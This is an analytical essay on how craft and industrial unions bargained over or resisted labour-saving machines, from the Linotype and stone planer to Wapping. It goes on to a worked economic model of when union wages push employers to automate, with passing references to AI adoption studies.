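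This is good evidence that printers were worth hiring, but it doesn't show that the union made no difference. Non-union offices could recruit operators who had trained at union newspapers, so their choice to hire printers partly resulted from the union's policy. Women were about 15 percent of printers in 1900 but only 5 percent of machine operators in 1904. Barnett took this as a sign that employers did not want to substitute cheaper labour, but it might equally mean that women were kept from learning the machine.

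### Stonecutters and the planer

The stone planer smoothed building stone and cut mouldings, work that stonecutters had done with hammer and chisel. On average, one planer did the work of seven or eight stonecutters. Contractors began to use it widely around 1895, and by 1915 it was standard equipment across the United States, with about 1,000 machines in use.

The Chicago stonecutters tried restrictions before they tried a ban. In 1896 they struck and won an eight-hour limit on running planing machines. The contractors "simply put in more planers", the union's secretary wrote. In 1898 the union demanded four hand cutters for every planer and, after ten weeks on strike, settled for two cutters per planer. The next year it refused to work in any yard that used planers, and on June 1, 1899, every planer in Chicago stopped. The ban idled more than $100,000 worth of machinery, but it lasted only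 until the building-trades strike of 1900. The employers then set up a rival union that accepted unrestricted use of machinery.

In 1900 the national stonecutters' union barred planed stone from any city that had got rid of its planing machines. The rule divided the union's branches, because stonecutters near the quarries wanted to finish planed stone and ship it, while those in the cities wanted to cut the stone themselves. Quarry branches would often apologise and explain that they had already finished the order. The union dropped the rule in 1908. In 1913, after years of fighting the contractors and another rival union, it signed a treaty giving up its claims over the machines, apart from some local exceptions.

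St. Louis was one place where the ban held. The city's other building unions made it very hard for contractors to use machine-cut stone, and no planers came in between 1900 and 1915, a large part of a working life. But Barnett found that the unions which delayed machines did not use the extra time to move their members into other work.

He estimated that the planer and other new tools had displaced about half of the country's 20,000 to 25,000 stonecutters from the trade by 1915. Planing made stone cheaper, but builders didn't buy more of it because they were turning to concrete and terracotta. It is unclear how much of a stonecutter's skill was still needed to run the planer. Some shops put labourers on the machines, while others paid stonecutters' wages even where no union required it.

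Stonecutters who kept their jobs did surprisingly well. Between 1900 and 1907 their hourly wages rose by about 20 percent, compared with about a third for bricklayers and 17 percent for granite-cutters, whose work was more like theirs. Over the longer period to 1915, the stonecutters fell slightly behind the granite-cutters. Their working week was already short, at under 46 hours in 1907, and they cut it by less than the other trades did.

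### Bottle blowers and three kinds of machine

Glass-bottle blowers faced three kinds of machine in about twenty years. Skilled workers still gathered the molten glass and operated the press on the semi-automatic machine, which spread from 1898. At first, this machine could make only wide-mouthed jars and bottles.

Two unions claimed the work on the jar-making machine and treated it differently. In the early 1890s the Flint Glass Workers insisted on limiting the machine's output so that labour would cost as much as it did by hand. The owner of the patent, D. C. Ripley, stopped making the jars himself and licensed non-union factories to do it. He later testified that his licensees had first had to "rid themselves of the domination of the union". The Glass Bottle Blowers instead told Ball Brothers, the largest maker of fruit jars, that they wouldn't interfere with the machines but expected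 the firm to give their members a chance to run them. The union won jobs for some members and eventually gained control over most of the machines.

By 1905 there were 250 semi-automatic machines, enough to replace about 1,500 hand blowers in a trade that had started with about 6,000. Few blowers had to leave the trade, mostly because Americans were buying far more bottles for reasons unrelated to the machine. The number of hand blowers rose to 9,000. Machine operators at first earned perhaps half what they had made as blowers, but by 1905 skilled operators had caught up. Hand blowers' pay rose too, and their union ended the Saturday night shift.

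The Owens machine sucked up the glass and formed the bottle without a blower, while an unskilled attendant watched. In 1906 its makers put the labour cost of a gross of pint beer bottles at 10 cents, compared with $1.47 by hand. There were 8 machines in the 1905–06 season and 200 by 1917, each able to do the work of about 54 hand blowers.

The Blowers didn't try to stop the machine. They took fewer apprentices, shared out the remaining work, and offered easy terms to employers who used improved semi-automatic machines, since those still needed skilled men. They also refused to cut the rates for hand work until 1909. By then 3,000 of them were unemployed, and employers were threatening to leave the national wage talks. The union accepted cuts of 10 to 20 percent on the heavier bottles, and further cuts in 1912 and 1914. The cuts kept a few hand plants open a little longer but did very little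 to slow the machine's spread, much as the Webbs would have predicted.

In 1909 the union took 6 percent of working members' earnings to compensate unemployed bottle blowers, paying $7 a week to married men and $5 to single men. Unions controlled about 9,600 skilled bottle workers, including apprentices, in 1907, but only about 4,000 by 1917. A hand blower's average pay fell from roughly $7 a day to $6 over about the same period, while union wage rates in general rose by 27 percent.

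From about 1917, employers replaced the semi-automatic machines with devices that fed glass to the machine automatically. The union got its members jobs as attendants, at 50 cents an hour in 1918. About a third of the 2,000 semi-automatic operators found work this way.

The industry had also employed at least 8,000 unskilled helpers, mostly boys, and nine tenths of their work had gone by 1924. The union admitted only skilled workers until 1914, so for most of this period the helpers had nobody to bargain for them.

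### Did the union's policy decide the outcome?

Barnett's cases allow a rough test because the unions chose different policies and the machines left them with very different amounts of skilled work.

| Machine | Main union policy | Hand workers matched by one operator | Old skill still needed | Jobs in the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | Accept it and claim the work | 4 | Nearly all | Grew after early losses |
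| Stone planer | Restrict or ban it | 8 | Some, but disputed | About half lost |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | Blowers accepted it, Flints resisted | 4 in its best form | Some | Grew |
| Owens bottle machine | Accept it and share the remaining work | 18 in its latest form | None | More than half lost |

The bottle blowers are the clearest comparison. Their union accepted both the semi-automatic machine and the Owens machine, but its members mostly kept their trade after the first and lost it after the second. The Owens machine needed far fewer people and none of their skill. Demand doesn't explain the difference, since bottle production roughly doubled between 1904 and 1917. Barnett concluded that unions could control the number of jobs lost "within only very narrow limits". He had only a handful of cases, all involving strong unions in one country, and I can't judge beyond what they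 show.

Whether a machine needed skilled workers didn't also determine the union's policy. The Flint Glass Workers resisted a machine that needed pressers, a job their own members did, while the Blowers accepted the Owens machine, which needed no blowers. Barnett thought it mattered who controlled the union. The stonecutters' national body was weak, so Chicago could set the policy. The printers' local unions couldn't strike without permission from national officers, who thought resistance was futile. This doesn't explain the Flint Glass Workers, whose national officers were firmly in charge and still resisted.

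Strong craft unions usually ended up bargaining, even if they resisted at first, so which response looks typical also depends on the year examined. In the summer of 1899, the stonecutters' policy in Chicago was a complete ban. Both of the unions that resisted eventually came to terms, the Flints with a price list for machine-made bottles in 1896 and the stonecutters with their treaty in 1913.

Bargaining did not clearly work better. The stonecutters fought the planer and lost, but their wages held up better than those of the more cooperative bottle blowers. Barnett attributed this to the employers. Stone contractors had little money tied up in equipment, and the other building unions helped the stonecutters enforce their rates. Bottle manufacturers had invested heavily in hand plants that would be nearly worthless unless wages fell, so they pushed much harder for wage cuts.

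Bargaining gave union members a better claim to the work that remained after a machine arrived. For the printers, that meant thousands of well-paid jobs, at least until new typesetting methods arrived after 1945. The stonecutters might also have won the planer jobs if they had asked for them from the start, but there was only about one such job for every ten stonecutters.

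## What did the large automation deals and strikes of the twentieth century deliver?

Barnett's craft unions argued mostly about who would run a new machine and at what rate of pay. From the 1940s, some unions asked instead to be paid for the work that machines took away. Employers set up funds, bought out old work rules or promised workers jobs for life, and in return they could use the technology largely as they liked. Four of the best-known disputes of the century ended roughly this way. In a fifth, at Wapping in east London, the employer sacked everyone who went on strike.

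### Musicians and the recording ban

Silent films gave musicians work. Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, counts 22,000 in the pits of American theatres in 1926, the year films with sound reached the public. A fifteen-piece orchestra cost a theatre $46,800 a year in wages, while sound equipment for a large house cost at most $15,000 to install. The number of theatre musicians fell to about 19,000 in 1929 and under 14,000 in 1930, then settled at around 5,000. The Depression added to the losses, but with savings that large, most theatres would have dropped their orchestras anyway.

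Theatres with sound equipment could stay open without musicians, and in 1931 Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, admitted that the union could no longer strike successfully. Some branches wanted members to refuse to record for films, but Weber thought the studios would hire the best players away from the union. He instead spent nearly $1 million on a publicity campaign against "canned music", which slowed the job losses a little at most.

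By the time James Petrillo became president of the American Federation of Musicians in 1940, records played on radio and jukeboxes were taking work that might have gone to live bands. But musicians had to make those records, which gave the union some leverage in a strike. On August 1, 1942, Petrillo stopped all recording by the union's members, who numbered roughly 136,000 according to History News Network's *When Musicians Went on Strike*. The broadcasters' association, NAB (1943), pointed out in a bulletin that he had called the strike without making any demand. He had told the union's convention that he would allow records if the companies could guarantee that people would play them only at home or in the armed forces, but courts had already ruled that nobody could enforce a limit to home use. So the ban began as an attempt to block the technology, or at least its commercial use. It became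 a negotiation in February 1943, when the union proposed that the companies pay a fee on each record into a fund for unemployed musicians.

The companies could wait at first because they had stockpiled recordings, and a wartime shortage of shellac already limited how many discs they could press. In a Gallup poll, 73 percent of the public favoured legal action against Petrillo. But the courts treated the ban as a labour dispute and let it stand, the members kept to it, and the British musicians' union stopped exports of records to America. Decca settled in September 1943 and soon had almost all the new songs to itself. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944, when they feared losing their stars to Decca. By then Petrillo had defied the National War Labor Board and turned down a request from President Roosevelt.

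About 600 companies eventually signed. They paid between a quarter of a cent and five cents a record, or 2.5 percent of the price for the most expensive records, into a fund that the union controlled. The fund collected more than $4.5 million on recordings made up to the end of 1947. The union spent almost all of this on nearly 19,000 free performances at schools, veterans' hospitals and similar places, which provided about 450,000 single engagements at an average of roughly $10 each.

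Steady work did not come back. In 1947, only about 32,400 of the union's 216,000 members made their whole living from music. American radio stations had 2,450 permanent staff musicians in 1949, and Leiter reports a further decline after that. Petrillo's real target had been the radio stations, but the settlement cost them nothing because the price of records didn't go up. It is uncertain how many jobs musicians had lost to records. A War Labor Board panel thought radio had not displaced live music at all. Some of the later losses were due to the Lea Act of 1946, which barred the union from making stations pay for musicians they didn't need.

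The musicians who made the records lost income so that the union could win the deal, but the royalties went to other people, many of whom worked mainly outside music. Berliner (2016), writing as a session player in *Another Take on James Petrillo*, calls Petrillo the session players' "enemy". They lost 27 months of recording income, and then most of their 1948 recording income when Petrillo called a second ban and replaced the first fund, which conflicted with a new federal labour law. Berliner quotes a 1956 magazine article reporting that $2.08 million went to 179,000 recipients in one year, an average of $11.60 each. In 1958 a breakaway guild of Los Angeles players took over bargaining for television musicians. To win the players back, the federation agreed in 1961 to give half of the fund's money from records to the musicians who had played on them.

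### Coal miners and the 1950 agreement

John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers, wanted more machines in the mines. Coal was losing customers to oil and gas, and the industry had many small, inefficient mines. According to e-WV's *Mechanization Agreement*, the union decided in the late 1940s to encourage mechanisation to reorganise the industry. The union expected this to cut costs, strengthen the larger companies and force marginal mines to close, including some where its members worked.

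The miners' union still had plenty of strike leverage, because nobody could yet mine coal without large numbers of miners. About 370,000 of them stopped work on February 6, 1950. By the time the strike ended a month later, they had won 70 cents a day more in wages, and the mine owners had raised their payment to the union's welfare and retirement funds from 20 to 30 cents a ton, as the New Zealand Press Association's *Settlement of Strike* reported. At 30 cents a ton, the roughly 500 million tons the country mined that year would have brought in $150 million, though non-union mines paid nothing. The owners could still mechanise as much as they liked, and the miners had no job guarantee.

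By federal counts, American soft-coal mines employed about 416,000 people in 1950, 169,000 in 1960 and 140,000 in 1970. Falling demand explains part of the loss in the 1950s. Output fell from about 516 million tons in 1950 to 416 million in 1960, which would have eliminated about 80,000 jobs if output per worker had stayed the same. The mines lost almost 250,000, so about two thirds of the loss came from higher output per worker. Falling demand explains none of the loss over the full twenty years, because output in 1970 was around 600 million tons, well above the 1950 level.

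This way of dividing up the loss is crude. Output per worker also rose because small mines closed and companies dug more coal from the surface. If coal had stayed expensive, it would presumably have lost even more customers, so some of the jobs lost to machines would have disappeared anyway.

Lewis's agreement was generous to the miners who kept their jobs and did little for the rest. The owners paid into the miners' health and welfare fund by the ton, so its income didn't shrink just because there were fewer miners, but it did shrink when sales fell. Facing South's *The Rise and Fall of the UMW Fund* describes how this exposed miners' benefits to every slump in the industry, in the same years as the machines arrived. Lewis also acknowledged that the owners could end the fund by refusing to renew a contract when it ran out.

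### West Coast dockworkers

Until the late 1950s dockworkers moved most cargo piece by piece, in slings and by hand. The union on the Pacific coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had built up many rules about this work. They limited the weight of a sling load, fixed the size of work gangs and required dockworkers to handle some cargo more than once. Some of the rules were not in the contract. Shipping containers and other new equipment would be worth much less to employers while these rules stood, and one contract covered the whole coast, so a shipping line couldn't avoid them by using another Pacific port. The union's leverage therefore came from the rules and the threat of a coast-wide strike to defend them.

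The union's leader, Harry Bridges, gave up the rules in exchange for money. PMA's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the contract as published by the employers' Pacific Maritime Association, revised the old agreements to remove restrictions on efficient working. The version in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960) adds that these included "unwritten but existing" union restrictions. Employers could change work methods and use labour-saving devices if they followed the safety provisions. In return, they put about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund that paid men a lump sum at retirement, helped them retire early and guaranteed wages if machinery cut their hours.

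Cargo grew fast in the 1960s, and employers never had to pay out on the wage guarantee. As containers spread, the men still working came to like the bargain less. In 1971 they struck, demanding among other things a full week's work or pay and more control over container jobs. The workforce shrank over the two decades after 1960, mostly because employers didn't replace men who left, while the ports handled far more cargo.

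New York's dockworkers had a different union but got a similar deal, and the job figures there are clearer. Freeman (2000), in *Working-Class New York*, describes a 1964 agreement, reached after a strike, in which the union accepted smaller gangs and the employers guaranteed regular dockworkers 1,600 hours' pay a year, whether or not there was work. A charge on each ton of cargo funded the guarantee. The port had more than 35,000 registered men in 1954, 21,600 in 1970 and about 8,000 in 1989, when those 8,000 moved 50 percent more goods than the 35,000 had. The fall in jobs therefore wasn't due to a lack of trade. Containers can't explain all of the fall, because a public commission had been removing casual workers from the register since the 1950s, before containers mattered much.

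On the Pacific coast, only fully registered "A" men could claim the 1960 benefits, according to *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, an encyclopedia article. Partly registered "B" men, who belonged to the union's own system but got work after the "A" men, gained least. They could claim only the ordinary welfare benefits. Men whom the employers never hired also lost out.

The union kept control of the work for those who did get in. PMA's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) puts average earnings of full-time registered dockworkers at $243,000 in 2024, and the largest pension at $97,680 a year. The employers have an interest in advertising these figures, and the 1960 deal deserves only some of the credit because sixty years of later contracts and strikes also contributed to this pay and these pensions. Still, the figures show that a union can keep its power after it gives up its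 restrictions on machinery.

### New York's newspaper printers

Printers secured the Linotype jobs in the 1890s and kept them for about eighty years. In New York their local union, known as Big Six, controlled the composing rooms so thoroughly that even the foremen were members. Freeman describes it as having "a virtual veto over automation". By the early 1960s the publishers wanted to run the typesetting machines from punched paper tape, which people outside the building could prepare, and to move to photographic and computerised typesetting.

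Big Six struck on December 8, 1962, and the publishers it had not struck locked out their workers. Both sides could hold out for a long time because all the papers but the Daily News had strike insurance, and printers across the country gave 3 percent of their earnings to support the strikers. The New York Post was the first paper to break with the other publishers. After 114 days, the printers won better pay, a token cut in hours, strict limits on tape, a ban on layoffs caused by tape, and a share of the savings.

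For the next decade the printers came close to blocking the technology by contract. TIME's *Unions* reported that when the Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the wage savings, and the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, got rid of the computer. In 1965 the papers bargained away their right to new forms of automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019). The article's title refers to another contract right, which let printers reset advertisements that had arrived ready to print and then melt down the type.

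Several New York newspapers closed, including the Mirror in 1963 and the Herald Tribune in 1966, and by 1974 only three big ones were left. Television, the move to the suburbs and long strikes all hurt them, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. Most of the composing-room jobs at the closed papers were lost before computers had replaced anyone.

The printers lost most of their leverage in May 1974, when they began a slowdown at the Daily News and the managers published the paper without them. According to an account quoted by History of Information, a website on the history of media, the News could produce two million papers a day with every printer on strike. Bertram Powers, the head of Big Six, had probably expected something like this. In September 1973 he had attended a printing trade show disguised as an apprentice, and a salesman had told him that the newest equipment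 could make union printers irrelevant.

He still got an eleven-year contract with a lifetime job guarantee for 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes at the News and the Times, 810 of them at the Times, by the count in History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Each got six months' paid leave, and those willing to retire got $2,500. The two papers got an unlimited right to automate, drop the old work rules and shrink the workforce by attrition. Members approved the contract by 1,009 to 41, as TIME's *The Press* reported.

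The Times set its last issue on Linotypes in July 1978, and within a few years the composing rooms were, in Freeman's words, "ghost towns". Much of the work continued elsewhere. In *Cold Type*, a study of the city's newspapers after the change, Hochwald (1988) found that skilled jobs held mostly by men had been replaced partly by clerical jobs, which employers treated as women's work, and partly by professional and technical ones. The printers' national union had to merge into the Communications Workers. The change also weakened the other newspaper unions, because managers could now publish during most strikes. The News and the Post took advantage of this in the 1990s.

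A lifetime job guarantee protects workers only if the employer is willing to honour it or the union can enforce it. The Washington Post signed one in 1974, when it had about 1,000 printers. About 20 percent of those with regular positions took a buyout at once, and the paper offered more buyouts every two or three years, according to the postal workers' union (APWU, 2003). At the Chicago Sun-Times, 96 printers held a guarantee that lasted until they resigned, retired or died. They had to take legal action and won a finding that the company was trying to make them leave, according to CWA's *Chicago Sun-Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling*. Fox News (2015) reported that the New York Times Company, when it owned the Boston Globe, told the union for the paper's editorial and business staff that the Globe could not survive unless lifetime guarantees ended.

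### Wapping

Rupert Murdoch's News International printed its four national newspapers around Fleet Street in London, where some presses dated from 1913. The print unions controlled hiring and crew sizes, and some papers paid for "ghosts", workers on the rota who never turned up. Murdoch secretly fitted out a new plant two miles away at Wapping. The technology he planned to use would put 90 percent of the printers out of work, according to *The Wapping Dispute*, an account by the TUC, Britain's main union federation.

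When 5,500 workers went on strike on January 24, 1986, they had almost no leverage. The plant was ready, members of the electricians' union were there to run it, and a non-union haulage company delivered the papers. News International dismissed all the strikers immediately, and because they were on strike, it avoided an estimated £40 million in redundancy pay, according to the encyclopedia article *Wapping dispute*. For a year the unions picketed the plant and tried to stop the papers' distribution, and a court seized their assets because some of this was illegal. Their leaders sought a settlement throughout, but Murdoch was in no hurry, according to a speaker at a historians' seminar written up by History & Policy (2011). The unions gave up in February 1987.

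The strikers eventually got some money but never got their jobs back. The company has not recognised the unions since, according to Marx Memorial Library's *Wapping Dispute*. *Fatally Divided* (Blissett, 2016) notes that many other newspaper employers then stopped recognising the print unions too.

By the TUC's count, 670 new printers at Wapping did the work of 6,800 people on Fleet Street. Falling demand explains little of that drop, because Murdoch's company kept publishing the same four papers. Some of the saving must have come from ending overstaffed crews, which required no new technology. The Morning Star, a left-wing daily, argued on the dispute's fortieth anniversary that it was never about technology and that Murdoch had always planned to destroy the unions. He may well have, but he could do it only because the new equipment needed so few printers.

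### Leverage and the terms

| Dispute | Could the employer run without the workers? | What the workers got | Jobs afterwards | Who lost most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording ban, 1942–44 | Only until old recordings ran out | A fee on each record, paid into a fund | Radio staff jobs still declining after 1949 | Recording musicians |
| Coal, 1950 | No | Higher pay and 30 cents a ton for welfare | 416,000 in 1950, 140,000 in 1970 | Miners who lost their jobs |
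| West Coast docks, 1960 | No | Retirement money and a wage guarantee | Fell, mostly by attrition | "B" men and men never hired |
| New York printers, 1962–74 | Not in 1962, but the News could by 1974 | A ban on layoffs, then jobs for life | 1,785 kept for life, few or none replaced | Would-be printers |
| Wapping, 1986 | Yes | A cash settlement, late | 670 doing the work of 6,800 | The 5,500 strikers |

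The dockworkers and the New York printers made the classic attrition deal, in which existing workers do well and the occupation shrinks as they leave. The coal agreement paid the miners who stayed and let the others go, though it is often mentioned alongside these deals. The musicians' fund didn't protect anyone's job.

Leverage explains much of the difference. The musicians' union lost to sound films, when theatres no longer needed its members, then won against the record companies, which did need them. Freeman recalls that at the end of the Second World War, New York's elevator operators could paralyse the city by stopping work. They lost that leverage when passengers began pushing the buttons themselves. The number of operators fell from over 24,000 in 1950 to about 11,000 in 1970, and the most their union could get for those who lost their jobs was termination pay, pensions and retraining.

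The 1974 printers' contract doesn't fit so well. The Daily News had just shown that it could print without its printers, yet it guaranteed them jobs for life. One likely reason is that the publishers had signed away the right to automate and needed the union's consent to regain it without years of litigation and strikes. The guarantee was also cheaper than it sounds, since every retirement reduced the bill. American employers could permanently replace workers who struck over pay and conditions, but they couldn't lawfully fire them for striking. British law let Murdoch dismiss his whole workforce at once and avoid redundancy payments. So a union's strength depends on how expensive the law and the existing contract make it to do without the workers, as well as on whether the machines can run.

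It is unclear how much credit even the good deals reflect on unions. Dertouzos and Quinn (1985), in *Contractual responses to structural changes in labor markets*, studied how American daily newspapers introduced new typesetting technology. They found that displaced workers with long-term contractual relationships were likely to get some compensation, however the workers were organised. Market conditions and institutions affected the form it took. They concluded that workers have little reason to resist new technology, since employers consider workers' welfare when they introduce it. Within a year, Murdoch introduced new technology without regard for his workers' welfare. His company was British and operated under British law, but the case suggests that their conclusion holds only where the employer has some reason to avoid conflict with workers.

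### Was managed decline the best result available?

Defenders of these deals can reply that the jobs were going anyway, and that a union that gets its members safely to retirement has done about as well as anyone could. Freeman more or less agrees, calling it "a magnificent accomplishment" that a generation of printers and dockworkers lived out their lives in security while their occupations nearly vanished. He also thinks New York's unions could have had only a modest effect on the city's economy. Most other big cities in the Northeast and Midwest lost manufacturing jobs at least as fast.

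The alternative could be much worse, as workers at the American Safety Razor factory in Brooklyn found out in 1954. The company was moving to a cheaper town in Virginia rather than automating, but the union faced much the same choice. In August the union verbally agreed to a package of severance, early retirement and moving expenses. It kept campaigning to stop the move, however, and the company refused to sign until the campaign ended. Six hundred workers then occupied the plant for two weeks. The company withdrew the whole package and eventually took only eighteen production workers to Virginia. Six months after the plant closed, 74 percent of the members the union surveyed were still out of work.

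New York's garment union held wages down to keep manufacturers in the city, which probably slowed the job losses, but workers weren't compensated for the decline. Employment in the trade still fell from 340,700 in 1950 to 241,300 in 1965, and hourly pay went from ten cents above the city's manufacturing average to twenty-two cents below it.

Neuschatz (2017), in *As the Ink Fades*, blames the printers' union for failing to adapt as typesetting moved from print shops to office desks. Hochwald's findings partly support this, because the new system still had jobs and other people got them. But many of these jobs were clerical, and a printer with a lifetime guarantee at a craftsman's wage had no reason to want one. To adapt, the union would have had to organise the people who took them.

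Shorter hours were another way to share out the work, and New York's construction electricians won them. In January 1962, 9,000 of them struck for eight days and got a basic working week of 25 hours, plus a compulsory hour of paid overtime each day. The city's mediator found that this created new jobs, though fewer than expected. The deal also helped outsiders. Under it, the union took on 1,020 apprentices, over 200 of them Black or Puerto Rican, in a trade that had recruited mostly members' sons. The electricians could be generous because they had plenty of work, unlike the printers in 1974. That year the newspaper publishers refused to shorten the printers' week, fearing that the other newspaper unions would ask for the same. The printers' union, Big Six, would have had a better chance in 1963, when the papers still needed its members, but it settled for a token cut in hours.

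## Does bargaining give employers a reason to automate?

Most of the unions in these disputes assumed that employers would adopt the machines whatever the unions did. But a union can speed up automation by raising pay, because the employer then saves more by replacing workers. This is the main economic objection to relying on unions to protect jobs. It applies only to machines in a certain price range and to one kind of bargaining.

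### A hundred workers and a machine

Suppose a firm employs 100 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, or 200,000 hours in total. Their union has won them $30 an hour. They could earn $20 elsewhere, so their union wage premium is $10 an hour. A machine can do the same work for $24 per hour of labour replaced, including its purchase price, power and repairs.

If the wage is fixed and the employer is free to buy the machine, automating saves it $6 an hour, or $1.2 million a year. The workers move to $20 jobs and lose a total of $2.0 million a year. They lose more than the employer gains, so there must be a deal that is better for both sides. Any wage between $20 and $24 would be. At $22, for example, the employer would pay $2 an hour less than the machine costs, and the workers would earn $2 an hour more than they could elsewhere.

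It is still a large pay cut, and the workers have no reason to accept it unless they believe the employer will otherwise install the machine. If their contract lets them veto the machine, they can refuse the cut and keep their $30.

Now suppose the machine costs $15 an hour. Automating saves the employer $3.0 million a year, and no wage can save the jobs, because the workers won't stay for less than $20 an hour and the employer won't pay more than $15. But the saving is bigger than the workers' loss, so the employer can pay the displaced workers between $2.0 million and $3.0 million a year ($20,000 to $30,000 each) for as long as their jobs would have lasted, and leave both sides better off.

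The union wage therefore changes the employer's decision only if the machine costs between $20 and $30 an hour. Above $30 nobody buys it, and below $20 a firm paying the ordinary wage would buy it too. Machines also tend to get cheaper, and when they do, the union wage mainly affects how soon the employer automates. If the cost falls by 10 percent a year, it takes almost four years to drop from $30 to $20, so the union firm automates that much earlier than other firms. If the cost halves every year, the difference is only seven months.

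### Bargaining over pay alone, or over machines too

Economists have a model for each way of bargaining in this example. In the "right to manage" model, the union and the employer bargain only over pay, and the employer then decides how many people to employ and what machines to buy. In the "efficient bargaining" model, they also bargain over jobs and machines, and reach a deal that neither could improve without making the other worse off. The objection to unions applies to the first model. Under efficient bargaining, the firm buys the machine only if it costs less than the $20 the workers could earn elsewhere, and the union's strength affects only how the two sides divide the money.

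American law pushes employers and unions towards the first model whenever it treats automation as a decision at the core of the employer's "entrepreneurial control". The 1950 coal agreement was also close to this model, since it left decisions about machinery to the owners. The 1960 West Coast dock agreement, in which the union gave up work rules in exchange for money, was closer to efficient bargaining.

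A union gives an employer less reason to automate if it takes its gains as a charge on output than if it takes them all as hourly pay. An employer that replaces a worker stops paying the wage, but the mine owners owed their payment per ton whether men or machines dug the coal.

### If displaced workers find no other job

The example so far assumes that every displaced worker moves straight into a $20 job. If none of them finds work, they lose their whole pay of $6.0 million a year. The $15 machine saves only half of that, so the employer can't compensate them fully out of the saving. In that case, both sides would do better if the workers stayed on at a wage under $15, though this is less than half their old pay. The saving can cover full compensation only if at least 75 of the 100 workers find other jobs at $20.

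Whether displaced workers stay in the labour force may depend on how fast other firms are automating. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models AI adoption in an economy with a limited number of retraining places. Levy Yeyati sets the model so that 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good when adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final level. When the same rise takes 4.4 years, the queue for retraining lengthens and 26 percent leave.

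If 8 of the 100 workers never work again, the group loses about $2.3 million a year, which the employer could still cover. If 26 never work again, the group loses just over $3.0 million a year, slightly more than the machine saves. These sums leave out time spent retraining, which would raise the loss, and any pension or benefits, which would lower it. Still, a severance deal that an employer can afford when it automates alone may be unaffordable when many firms automate at once.

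### Automation aimed at well-paid jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that employers aim automation at jobs that pay rents, meaning pay above what the same worker could get elsewhere. Extra pay for danger or scarce skills doesn't count. Union contracts can create rents, and so can licensing rules or an employer's decision to pay well so that staff work hard. If a new technology could do several jobs equally well, an employer saves most by using it where the rent is highest.

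They consider this wasteful as well as hard on the workers. The net gain to the firm and its workers together is the firm's saving minus the workers' loss. In dollars per hour, for the $24 machine, that is

(30 − 24) − (30 − 20) = 20 − 24 = −4.

The union wage of $30 cancels out of the two sides' combined total because the employer pays what the workers receive. Automation therefore benefits the two sides together only if the machine costs less than the workers could earn elsewhere. But the employer compares the machine's cost with the union wage, so it buys the machine at $24 even though this leaves the two sides $800,000 a year worse off in total.

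Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this with American data from 1980 to 2016. Within detailed demographic groups, they found that automation had reduced wages most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where one would expect to find people with unusually good jobs for their group. The groups most exposed to automation had also moved out of jobs that showed signs of rents, such as low quit rates and large pay losses for people who were laid off. On average, the jobs lost to automation had paid about 35 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere. By their estimate, automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3 percent over the period, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain.

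This is good evidence that automation has hit well-paid jobs, but it isn't specific to unions. A non-union firm that pays above the market rate has the same reason to automate, so the objection applies to good pay however workers get it. The productivity estimate also assumes that above-market pay doesn't fall when a machine threatens the job. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that efficient bargaining is an exception.

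Workers can respond to a cheaper machine by taking pay cuts, which reduces the saving from automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a case in which wages fall so far that workers keep their jobs but earn little more than it would cost to replace them with AI. Glass-bottle blowers tried pay cuts from 1909 to compete with the Owens machine, but the cuts hardly slowed its adoption.

### When employers hold back from investing

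Unions can also discourage investment, through what economists call the hold-up problem. Paul Grout analysed it in 1984 for firms and unions that can't sign binding contracts about future wages. Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on equipment that it can't resell but that will bring in $12 million after other costs, for a profit of $2 million. Once the firm has spent the money, the union can threaten to strike unless its members get half of the $12 million. The firm would then keep only $6 million and lose $4 million on the investment. A firm that expects this won't buy the equipment, so the workers get nothing either. Both would gain if the union could bind itself to ask for no more than $1 million.

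The New York Post's abandoned typesetting computer roughly fits this pattern. The Linotype is a counterexample, since publishers kept buying it even though a strong union claimed the jobs, perhaps because it saved so much labour.

Hold-up works against the first objection, because firms that high wages would lead to buy machines may hesitate if they fear the union's later claims. These effects don't necessarily cancel out. A union can claim the return on a machine only while the firm needs union members to run it, so a firm that fears such claims might prefer equipment that replaces nearly all its workers to equipment that makes them more productive. Theory alone can't settle whether unions lead to more or less automation, so economists have tried to measure the effect.

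### The self-acting mule

The self-acting mule is the best-known case of a machine built to defeat a union. A spinning mule drew out and twisted cotton on a moving carriage, and a skilled man had to control the carriage and wind on the finished yarn. These spinners were the best-paid workers in the mill, and when they struck, everyone else had to stop too.

According to *Richard Roberts by Samuel Smiles*, a Victorian account, a long strike in 1824 gave mill owners the idea of a spinning mule that ran by itself. Several mechanics told them it was impossible. A Mr Ashton of Stalybridge and two other owners then went to Richard Roberts, a Manchester engineer, who turned them down twice, at first saying he knew nothing about cotton spinning. On the third visit they appealed to his business partner, and by then Roberts had been thinking about the problem and thought he could solve it. He built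 the machine in four months and patented it in 1825. A few boys and girls could mind it and mend broken threads.

Smiles disliked strikers, and he tells much the same story about a machine for punching iron plates that Roberts designed in 1848, when contractors on the Conway bridge were having trouble with their workmen. But he also says that the idea of a self-acting mule wasn't new, though earlier versions had never come into practical use. *Richard Roberts*, in Grace's Guide, adds that a rival, Maurice de Jongh, patented one on the same day as Roberts. The 1825 machine was not a success. Roberts's firm spent £12,000 on development before it patented a better one in 1830, and by 1839 had recovered only £7,000 in profits.

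The machine was also slow to spread. In December 1836 many mill owners in Preston were still only considering it. According to a local newspaper, they were interested mainly because they wanted to employ adults, such as hand-weavers, to make up for the children whose work the latest Factory Act had restricted. Preston's spinners were on strike that winter, which may have been another reason that the newspaper left out.

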